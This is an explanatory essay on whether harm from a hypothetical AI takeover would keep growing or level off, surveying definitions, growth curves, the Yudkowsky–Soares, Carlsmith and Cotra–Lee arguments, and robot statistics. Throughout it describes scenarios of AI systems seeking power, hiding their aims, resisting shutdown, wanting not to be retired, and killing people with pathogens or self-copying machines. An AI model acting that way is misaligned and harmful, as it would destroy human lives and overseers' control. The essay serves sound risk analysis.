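# Does the harm from an AI takeover keep growing or level off?

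## What it means for harm to compound or level off

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth, against people's wishes. Most people who study the possibility think it would be very bad, but they disagree about how the harm would develop afterwards. Some think it would compound, because machines would build more machines, which would build others in turn, and the amount of damage added would rise over time. Others think it would level off, with the cumulative damage approaching a ceiling.

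*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from AISafety.info, argues that the harm from an AI takeover would keep growing because it would lack the limits of other disasters. A nuclear explosion does its damage within a blast radius, and antibodies limit a pandemic. An AI in uncontested control of the world would be more like a technological civilisation, which can keep spreading for as long as it finds matter and energy. This is a reply to people who point out that humans live in many remote places and have survived every disaster so far. The comparison doesn't settle much by itself, since a civilisation can grow without hurting anyone. A fuller argument would have to define takeover and harm, and explain how the growth of a takeover would produce harm.

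### Takeover, extinction and disempowerment

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with what its developers and users intended. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisations. The definition excludes cases in which AI systems bought that power from people and largely kept their side of the bargain. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AI systems with different motives could separately stop following human instructions, go on fighting and trading among themselves, and still end up with all the power between them. Humans would then be, in his words, "sidelined, or dead", though neither definition specifies how many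 would die.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which AI replaces human labour and thinking step by step, so that voting and consumer choice lose their influence over the state and the economy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from smaller harms that accumulate and eventually cross a threshold. Both papers address how people might arrive at the disaster, but whether harm compounds depends on what happens after AI systems hold power. Harm could keep growing or level off after either a fast or a slow arrival.

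*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction strictly, as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would not count. Forecasters often use a looser threshold. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected predictions about such disasters, defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The organisers asked separately about "catastrophic risk", meaning the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

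Redwood Research adds a time limit, requiring that the takeover cause everyone's death within 300 years. If machine industry spread slowly and killed the last survivors in year 400, their deaths would not count as extinction under this definition, even though the harm would clearly have kept growing. Redwood Research also counts as death altering someone's mind without consent so thoroughly that they become an extremely different person.

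Disempowerment means that people remain alive but have permanently lost control over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the loss of both meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic way to regain that influence. Disempowered people could still be numerous and prosperous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a related definition, which covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes between these two cases. Recovery is still possible in the first, but the second leaves a lock-in, a state of affairs that those in control can preserve for a very long time.

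### Four measures of harm

"Harm" can mean deaths, loss of control, damage to the habitat, or the loss of value the future would otherwise have held. Two people who measure different kinds of harm can agree on every event after a takeover and still disagree about whether the harm levelled off.

Deaths among people now living cannot exceed the current population, a little over eight billion. Michael Vermeer notes in Scientific American that a pathogen lethal to 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. If those survivors died later, the toll would rise by only a hundredth of one percent. So on this measure, the harm from any sufficiently deadly takeover levels off because few people are left to die. Survivors might also have children who later die, but that requires a population to persist.

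Loss of control also has a ceiling, and people could reach it on the first day. If AI systems already hold effectively all power, building a thousand more factories would not reduce human control any further. The time people spend without control can still increase. Eight billion people without control for a century would come to 800 billion person-years. But with a constant population, each year adds the same amount, so the total grows at a steady rate, neither compounding nor levelling off.

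Habitat damage has more room to grow. AISafety.info's examples include covering the Earth's surface with data centres and power plants, scorching it with waste heat, and taking planets apart for raw materials. This harm falls on other species as well as on people, and the damage to the Earth could be nearly total even if few people die. Redwood Research points out that an AI with a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while housing the humans in a shelter. Habitat damage also has a limit, since there is only one Earth to damage, but it could grow far beyond what the first factory causes before reaching that limit.

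Lost future value is the hardest of the four to define. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves also rejects the simple definition of an existential catastrophe as human extinction. On her account, the human case is special partly because only humans have any remotely realistic prospect of settling parts of the universe beyond Earth. Lost future value therefore includes the lives of people who might have lived there but don't exist yet.

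One can choose when to count this loss. If the takeover is irreversible, one can say that humanity lost its whole future at that moment and that everything afterwards is a consequence of that loss. The harm is then a single step, which fits the philosopher Toby Ord's idea, quoted by Kasirzadeh, of existential catastrophe as the decisive point of failure. One can instead count each planet or star as lost when the machines use it up, and then the harm grows as they expand. Who replaces the humans also matters. Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction as the end of humanity's prospects, but they add that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may well be beings whose interests matter morally, which would further complicate any total.

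### Three curves

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve published loss-of-control scenarios on two scales from 0 to 100. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. The paper leaves out disempowerment because its nature is uncertain. The two scales distinguish a brief disaster from a lasting one, but they don't show how the harm changes over time. A curve can show this, and three simple ones cover most of what the two sides have in mind.

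The curve for a passing shock is

D(t) = Dmax(1 − e^(−kt)),

where D is the cumulative harm after t years, Dmax is the ceiling and k sets the speed. At every moment the harm being added is proportional to the harm still left to do, so the additions shrink. Take a disaster with a ceiling of one million deaths and k = 0.5 per year. About 393,000 people die in the first year, and only about 500 between the fifteenth year and the twentieth. Real epidemics and asteroid impacts follow messier paths, but the total flattens in a broadly similar way.

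Exponential growth follows

K(t) = K0 × 2^(t/T),

where K is a stock of something, say robots, K0 is the stock at the start, and T is the doubling time, the time the stock takes to become twice as large. Here the additions are proportional to what already exists, so they grow. Start with 1,000 robots and a doubling time of one year, and there are more than a million after ten years and more than a billion after twenty. With a doubling time of ten years there would be 4,000 after twenty, which is why so much of the dispute turns on T.

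Logistic growth begins in the same way and then meets a limit, L:

K(t) = L / (1 + ((L − K0)/K0) × 2^(−t/T)).

The additions rise until the stock reaches half of L, then shrink. The table shows the million-death shock beside two robot populations. Both start at 1,000 robots with an initial doubling time of one year, and one has a limit of a million.

| Year | Deaths from the shock | Robots, logistic | Robots, exponential |
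|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 918,000 | 31,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 993,000 | 506,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 15 | 999,000 | 970,000 | 32,768,000 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 1,048,576,000 |

(All figures are rounded to the nearest thousand.)

In year five the two robot populations differ by about 3%. An observer with only the counts up to that point would struggle to tell which curve the robots were on. To tell, they would need to know something about the limit, such as how much ore there is or how much heat the planet can shed.

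AISafety.info itself expects the expansion to run into limits, such as the matter and energy in the solar system. So both sides can accept that growth would follow a logistic curve. They disagree about where the limit lies and whether people and their habitat would survive until the machines reached it.

### Capacity is not harm

The robots in the table are part of K, the stock of machines, factories and power plants. K measures capacity, and a rise in K causes harm only through its effects on people and their surroundings.

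The *AI 2027* scenario, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025, illustrates how an AI's industrial capacity can grow without a matching rise in deaths. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises its darker ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). For about three months, an AI expands around the human population, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds the remaining people too much of an impediment and releases biological weapons, which kill most people within hours. Buterin doubts that the biological attack would work so neatly, but the order of events is still instructive. Industrial capacity grows for three months with hardly any deaths, then almost all the deaths happen at once, and capacity can keep growing after the death toll no longer can.

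If the takeover is gradual, the harm follows a different curve. Suppose that machines occupy 1% of the land people need for food, and that this share doubles every year. After three years it is 8%, and people could probably adapt by farming the rest more intensively. After six years it is 64%, and before the end of the seventh year no land is left. The machines' capacity grows exponentially throughout, but the harm to people is slight at first, then rises very steeply, and stops growing when nobody is left to feed. It would stop growing much earlier if the machines built in the desert, or if they kept a reserve for humans and expanded everywhere else.

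The view that harm compounds depends on three claims: that capacity would keep growing, that the growth would damage something people care about, and that this thing would not run out early. Someone who expects harm to level off needs to reject only one of them.

### What kinds of evidence exist

No takeover has happened, so there is no direct data on how the harm would change over time. The evidence includes arguments about what a misaligned AI would want and what it would still need from people. It also includes calculations, such as Vermeer's comparison of the world's nuclear arsenal with its farmland, which concludes that there are too few warheads to irradiate all of the usable land. Past disasters show how other kinds of harm developed over time, and the current state of robots and AI agents gives some idea of how far machines are from running an industry alone.

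Redwood Research guesses that around 50% of living people would die after a takeover, in expectation, and that the chance of extinction is around 25%. It calls its work "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. Both figures cover only deaths in cases where humans have already lost control, not what would happen to the Earth or the long-run future.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that it never will, so a claim that the harm is permanent has to explain why the society could not recover later. Claims that harm has levelled off need the same caution. Ten years without further deaths would look like levelling off, but the same pause would be expected if the machines were still building somewhere else.

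## The case that harm keeps growing

People who expect the harm to compound argue that an AI in control of the world would keep acquiring energy, matter and computing power, because having more would help it pursue almost any goal and no one could stop it. Its mines and factories would supply the parts for more mines and factories, and its industry would grow until it reached physical limits. Well before then, the side effects would make the Earth uninhabitable, even for people the AI never had a reason to attack.

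The best-known version of this argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares don't think such an AI would have to be malicious to do harm. Most people wish orangutans well, yet people destroy orangutan forests to use the land for something else.

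### Why a takeover would differ from an accident

A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts such accidents with an AI that seeks power, by which he means whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money, computers and political influence would all count. An AI that malfunctions without seeking power might still do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people switch it off. A faulty trading program, for example, can lose only the money in the accounts it can reach. A power-seeking AI would try to reach more accounts and to stop people from closing them.

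Pathogens and computer viruses copy themselves, so the harm they cause can grow exponentially for a while, and Carlsmith calls them a closer analogy than nuclear contamination. But an epidemic flattens as it runs out of people to infect or as people respond to it, and a virus can't foresee a vaccine and prepare for it. For the harm from an AI to keep compounding, the AI would have to find new resources as the old ones ran short and also defeat the human response, which a capable planner might manage to do.

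Carlsmith offers this as a hypothesis about strategic, goal-directed systems, and notes that much of an automated economy might run on specialised systems that don't plan this way. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. Those figures include the chance that nobody builds such systems or that people keep control of them, so they are not estimates of what would follow a takeover.

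### From control to an uninhabitable Earth

Today, a company that wanted to cover a country in solar panels would face resistance from landowners, courts and eventually the police. AI systems that controlled the world would not face these obstacles. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems might gain that control without being smarter than people. The post assumes that training the first AI able to do a human's mental work takes far more computing power than running it. The computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies, equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could earn money, rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one. They could also recruit human allies to buy property, then use it to house servers and factories that nobody could easily shut down.

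All this assumes that the AI systems coordinate with one another against humanity, which the post accepts for the sake of argument. If they do, growth might begin before the takeover and help cause it. The takeover would then remove the remaining resistance to growth that was already under way.

The usual explanation for why an AI would use its freedom to acquire more resources is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI trying to prove theorems would benefit from more computers, an AI trying to cure diseases would benefit from more laboratories, and both would need electricity. So we can predict that an AI would seek resources without knowing its final goal. This argument shows that more resources would be useful to an AI, but not that it could never have enough.

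An AI that wanted more factories would need an industry that, unlike today's, could grow without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficient AI, which has enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing its own population without any human labour, mental or physical. If a plague killed every human, it could still repair its equipment, run the power stations and dig for more raw materials. Suppose that every thousand robots needed one human technician, and that there were a million technicians. The robot population would then stop growing at a billion, even if factories could make more. If robots could do the technicians' job too, only materials, energy and space would limit their number.

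*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes a superintelligence as an optimiser, a system that keeps pushing the world towards whatever state it ranks highest. To serve its goals, it might capture all the Sun's energy or cool the Earth's surroundings close to absolute zero to make computing more efficient. Humans can live in only a small share of the conditions that advanced technology could create, so a world arranged for some other purpose would be very unlikely to suit them.

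*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI wouldn't have to choose between the Earth and space, so it might not leave the planet alone just because space is far larger. Humans already had plenty of land when they moved into chimpanzee habitat, and both species of chimpanzee are now endangered, even though many people try to protect them. Any expansion into space would also have to start from Earth, where the simplest approach would be to use the ore and energy at hand.

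I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* recounts the book's fictional scenario, in which fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories, and the oceans boil. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Even some people who doubt the conclusion accept this part of the argument. In a reply to Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, but he accepted that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Redwood Research, which thinks extinction is unlikely, agrees that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all the power and no motive to keep people alive. The disagreement is mostly about whether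 AIs would have that motive. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a slight concern for people would probably take the wrong form.

### When nobody intends it

The argument so far assumes that the AI has a goal and a plan. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how a similar outcome could come about without either. They present it as a possibility that people can avoid, not as a forecast.

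The scenario begins with language models taking over business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 and make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. People befriend them, and more and more jurisdictions grant some of them legal rights. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, pledging to give their earnings to charity and small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main producers and consumers, so industries in which robots serve robots come to dominate the stock market.

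Then, in one region after another, land earns more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from farming. In some places, pollution rises to levels that poison people but not robots. People protest, but they have hardly any money and are a minority of the electorate. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining humans die of starvation or other side effects.

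In this scenario, the damage accumulates through the market as landowners make profitable decisions, even if no AI seizes power or plans to expand. Doubting that AI systems would have grand ambitions therefore doesn't rule out growth that kills people.

The scenario involves some intent, since the machines kill violent protesters "as pests", although the paper classes the deaths as unintentional. It also depends on debatable assumptions about economics and politics. Solar developers would have to want farmland even where they could build in a desert. Governments would have to give robots a share of political power, then fail to protect the food supply while human voters could still punish them for it.

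### Would an AI keep expanding?

The weakest step is the claim that an AI would keep acquiring resources after it had won. People want many things only up to a point. The book's supplement gives the example of a diver who will fight for air when the scuba gear fails but doesn't want an ever-growing stock of oxygen canisters. An AI might likewise want only as much energy as a single power plant could supply.

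Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a single unsatisfied preference would be enough to keep the AI expanding. Suppose that it values resources according to

V(R) = min(R, 1) + 0.001 × ln(1 + R),

where R is measured in power plants. The first term covers everything the AI can satisfy with one plant. The second is a weak preference that never runs out. Above R = 1 the first term stops rising but the second continues, so the AI would always rather have more.

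But going from one plant to a billion adds only about 0.02 in value, compared with about 1 from the first plant. A 2% risk of losing everything in the attempt would cancel that gain. So the argument works only if expansion is safe and useful and takes few resources. That is plausible for a superintelligence with uncontested control and machines to do the work, but less so for an AI whose control was insecure.

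The supplement adds that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is insatiable. If an AI had twenty independent preferences, each with a 90% chance of being easy to satisfy, the chance that all twenty were easy to satisfy would be about 12%. But the preferences might not be independent, because training that made one of them easy to satisfy might do the same to the others.

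Even an AI with one simple goal might keep using more resources. The supplement describes a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could always spend more energy checking that the car was red, or build more defences to keep anyone from repainting it. An AI that wanted to protect something until the end of time might gather matter to defend it against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. These examples work only if the AI cares about even tiny increases in the probability of success. If 99.9% certainty were enough, it would have no reason to continue after reaching it. Some goals can be fully satisfied but require enormous resources, so an AI that would be content with a few solar systems might still use up the Earth.

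Developers could try to build an AI that does just enough and then stops. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the supplement, argues that this wouldn't last. A very lazy person who found an easy way to create a harder-working mind would hand the work over to it, and a lazy superintelligence might do the same, or modify itself to stop being lazy. This shows that laziness alone gives an AI no reason to avoid creating such a successor, but not that the AI would create one. An AI that disliked large changes to the world as well as effort would have a reason not to.

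Redwood Research accepts that some AIs might dislike change or have no interest in fast growth. It expects this to improve people's chances only a little, partly because an AI's other activities might kill them anyway. Harm could still compound under slow growth, since an industry that doubled once a century would be about a thousand times larger after a thousand years. But people would have much longer to adapt or regain control.

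There are some hints that AI preferences can be modest. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions existing models that may prefer not to be retired, or to keep a public voice through a blog. Developers could easily grant such wishes. The post warns that granting them wouldn't work indefinitely, because there would still be a high risk of AIs vastly more powerful than humanity taking control, even if their aims were easy to satisfy. But an AI could take control without expanding for ever. One that seized power to guarantee itself a steady supply of reward might need only a well-defended data centre, unless it wanted the defence to be perfect.

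The philosopher Will MacAskill told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that developers should train AI systems to be very risk averse and pay them for their work. A risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world, so it might never attempt a takeover. If it did end up in control, however, caution could lead it to build up reserves and defences.

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* makes a more basic objection. Current systems apply their intelligence to tasks people give them, and their abilities come from training for task performance, not from selection for survival. If future systems stay like this, they may have no drive to expand. But this is mainly a reason to doubt that a takeover would happen, because an AI that had seized the world against people's wishes would presumably have been pursuing something.

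### Competition among AIs

Several AI systems might share power after a takeover. Redwood Research argues that industry would then expand fast even if only some of them wanted it to, unless the systems coordinated or the others actively fought the ones that were expanding.

Suppose one AI starts with 99% of the world's industry and never expands, while another starts with 1% and doubles the number of its factories every year. After seven years the second AI owns about 56% of the total, and after ten years about 91%, even though neither AI has changed its goals.

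The larger AI could respond by stopping the smaller one in the first few years, when it would have an overwhelming advantage and a strong reason to use it. AI systems might also agree on limits and inspect each other's factories, particularly if all of them stood to lose from a race. So competition would drive expansion only if the AIs that preferred restraint failed to enforce it early.

Competition also doesn't support the argument in every case, because it can push reluctant AIs to grow only where several of them hold power. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* assumes a superintelligence with uncontested control. Such an AI would have no current rivals to keep up with, so it would keep growing only because of its own goals or its fear of future rivals, which again raises the question of whether those goals are satiable.

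### If everyone dies at once

Yudkowsky has also described a much faster ending, in which a superintelligence kills everyone at nearly the same moment, before people know they are in a conflict. In his best-known example, microscopic machines copy themselves, spread unnoticed and then strike on a timer. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a motive for acting early. It argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build a competitor, and that killing them sounds easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt.

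On this view, about eight billion people die at once. After that, only the AI's physical expansion compounds, increasing the damage to whatever other life remains and the loss of planets and stars that people might have settled.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a somewhat slower case. By 2029, company-owned robots mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. War breaks out between robotics companies and governments, and one company releases lethal pathogens that kill most humans within months. The self-sustaining industry contributes to these deaths indirectly, by making the companies strong enough to fight.

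Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require everyone to die at once. As AI Frontiers explains, they treat humanity's defeat as an "easy call" and the way it would happen as a "hard call". In their story, an AI called Sable first engineers a virus that causes widespread cancer, so that people have to rely on gene therapies designed by AI. The lethal heat comes only after Sable has developed molecular machines and fusion reactors. While Sable is still securing its position, it benefits from people building and running its computers. An AI in that position would defeat itself by killing everyone at once, unless it could replace their labour almost immediately.

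## The case that harm levels off because AI still needs people

The computers that run AI need electricity, cooling, repairs and, every few years, new chips. Millions of people provide these things, in power stations, mines and factories across much of the world. An AI that wrecked human society would therefore wreck the industry it depends on, and the damage it did to the Earth would stop growing. If it understood this, it would keep people alive and working until machines could do all their jobs, which might take decades.

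AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses this argument against Yudkowsky's picture of everyone dying within the same second. It argues that the AI could lose such a conflict too, because today's AI depends on people to run power plants and make replacement parts for the electricity grid. GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's calculations, last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and each step relies on a few important companies spread around the world. Much of the knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

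Suppose that everyone died and left an AI with a million working chips, which failed at random after six years on average. The number still working after t years would be about

N(t) = 1,000,000 × e^(−t/6).

That leaves about 189,000 chips after ten years and 36,000 after twenty, and the electricity would probably fail long before the chips did. The stock of machines would shrink, but compounding requires it to grow.

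If an AI killed everyone and then collapsed because it still needed people, the death toll would stop growing only because nobody was left to die. So the argument is reassuring only if the AI foresees its collapse and cares about it. AI Impacts replies that an AI indifferent to its own survival would probably have no long-term goals, and so would have less reason to seize the world's resources. But it concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same.

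An AI might also gamble on learning to do everything itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be reckless even for an AI whose robots had perfect hands, since most people have fully capable hands and still find it hard to learn a trade. To be confident of surviving alone, the AI would have to practise making chips and running a power grid, which people would notice far more easily than lies about its aims. This argument assumes that the practice would look suspicious. If chip makers and power companies were already paying AI systems to run their plants, the AI could practise in the open.

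One reader of the post objected that it never considers how an AI might solve the problem. The reader accepted that an AI would need people for some time, but wanted to know how long. It might be less time than the present supply chain suggests, because a surviving AI wouldn't have to rebuild all of it. A capable AI might start with one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can work for decades, and carefully kept chips might too. The robots could salvage more of both from empty houses and data centres, and each extra chip could run another copy of the AI. Eventually they might make new chips with slow, simple equipment that would be unprofitable today.

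If chips lasted thirty years on average instead of six, about half would still work after twenty years. Growth would restart from almost nothing, and the apparent plateau would be a long pause. But the robots would have to take solar panels off roofs, wire them to batteries and repair one another, with nobody to help when they got stuck.

### What an AI would need to do without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. People were arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, and she wanted a more concrete target.

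Just to keep running without people, AI systems would have to maintain the power plants, the grid and the buildings that house their chips. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware, but those savings would run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers (the thin discs from which chips are made) and use lithography machines to print extremely fine circuit patterns on them. They would also have to build data centres and find new sources of power. Over time, the AI systems would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

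An AI with all these abilities might still need people. It might be able to run a power station while people still ran all the real ones, and if those people died, it might not get robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra doubts this gap between ability and use would last long. AI companies already try to automate their own research, and she expects chip makers and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She thinks regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by at most a couple of years. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten.

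In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming to explain how much machines can contribute while still depending on people. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their tractors and other machinery, but they would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared, because the machines would sit idle. She claims the same is true of every major sector of the economy. Machines reach what she calls "adequacy" in a sector when they can produce anything at all without people, however slowly. They reach "parity" when losing them would cut output more than losing all the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

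The share of work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to whether they could operate without people. If each of the million technicians in the earlier example could look after a hundred thousand robots instead of a thousand, the limit would rise from a billion robots to a hundred billion, but it would disappear only when the robots needed no technicians.

Dependence on people would make the growth of AI-run industry level off, but perhaps at a very high level. An industry a hundred times the size of today's could do enormous damage to the habitat while still needing human technicians. Those technicians would need air, water and food, which sets some limit on the damage, but that limit might not protect everyone else.

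### Cotra and Lee on how long it would take

In Asterisk, Cotra defended her ten-year forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee relies mainly on the record of robots taking longer than people expected. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see delivery robots from Starship, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, the need for human maintenance and thin profits. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot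 that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is their bad brains, which are improving quickly. Lee emphasizes their bodies more, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot by comparison. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot on it. She also gave the common reply that self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance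 with lasers), and robot hands might get by with different sensors too.

Robots' bad hands may be less of an obstacle than they seem, because people could adapt the work to the robots. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could probably do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

The need for repairs looks harder to overcome. Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need fixing after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heal minor cuts by itself. If a robot worked for five days between breakdowns and each repair took two days of another robot's time, the robots would spend 40% of their working time repairing one another. If each repair took five days, they would have no time left to build anything, and the robot population couldn't grow without human mechanics.

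Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he thinks reliability is much harder to forecast. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. He also expects companies to keep choosing simpler machines. A robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job cheaply if a person carries the boxes to it, so a company might have little reason to pay for a robot that can do the whole job.

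This is a good reason to expect people to remain useful, but it depends on what people cost. A company can hire somebody to carry boxes, but an AI worried that its workers might turn against it could prefer a robot that wouldn't, even if the robot were expensive. So an AI already in control might finish the automation that the market had left incomplete.

Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people have but never write down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on those jobs beforehand, because automating them would be profitable. Alternatively,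 AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that the profits would be so large. He guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that the remaining workers are there largely to fix machines. Cotra pointed out that AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips, so anything that helped build more factories would be valuable. Collier asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where automation would make less money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time.

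Her argument seems stronger for the chip factories than for the obscure suppliers, and an AI would need both. Learning by trial and error also takes time. An AI could take as long as it needed if people were still around, but after a sudden extinction it would have to learn before its power and spare parts ran out.

Cotra also mentioned a route that avoids most of these problems, in which a superintelligence might direct laboratory research by people and robots to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that enough clever AI would probably figure something out, but that it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Living cells are proof that self-copying machinery is possible, but we can't infer from them how soon anyone could design a version that makes computers. The two forecasts are hardest to test on this point.

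### What today's robots do

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main source of statistics, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that the world's factories have 5 million industrial robots. The stock grew by 9% in 2025, when factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, 354,000 of them (59%) in China. The IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. The total has slightly more than doubled in seven years, and people built, installed and repaired the robots throughout that time.

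Workers still far outnumber robots. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 people. Even South Korea, which has the highest figure, has more than nine employees per robot. The accompanying photographs show robots welding car bodies, stacking boxes on pallets and packing egg tarts.

A few of the pictured robots do jobs that a self-sufficient industry would need. Robots made by Yaskawa assemble other robots, mobile robots carry materials around a semiconductor plant in Switzerland, and a system from Comau installs solar trackers, the mounts that turn panels towards the Sun. Each machine does a narrow job in a place that people have prepared for it. The pictures come from the manufacturers, so they are better evidence of what the robots can do than of how often people have to step in.

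Humanoid robots are closer to the general-purpose workers that Cotra has in mind, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one worldwide estimate of 19,100 shipments and another, from Counterpoint Research, of more than 22,000, up nearly 300% on a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of another industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000.

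Counterpoint counted over 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Most of the growth came from services such as shops, amusement parks and public transport. One Chinese chain of amusement parks expects to have about 1,000 humanoids by the end of the year. Robots also work every day in some Chinese pharmacies, after a successful pilot. In factories, warehouses and logistics, companies use humanoids mostly in experiments, though Counterpoint expects faster growth there in the first half of 2027.

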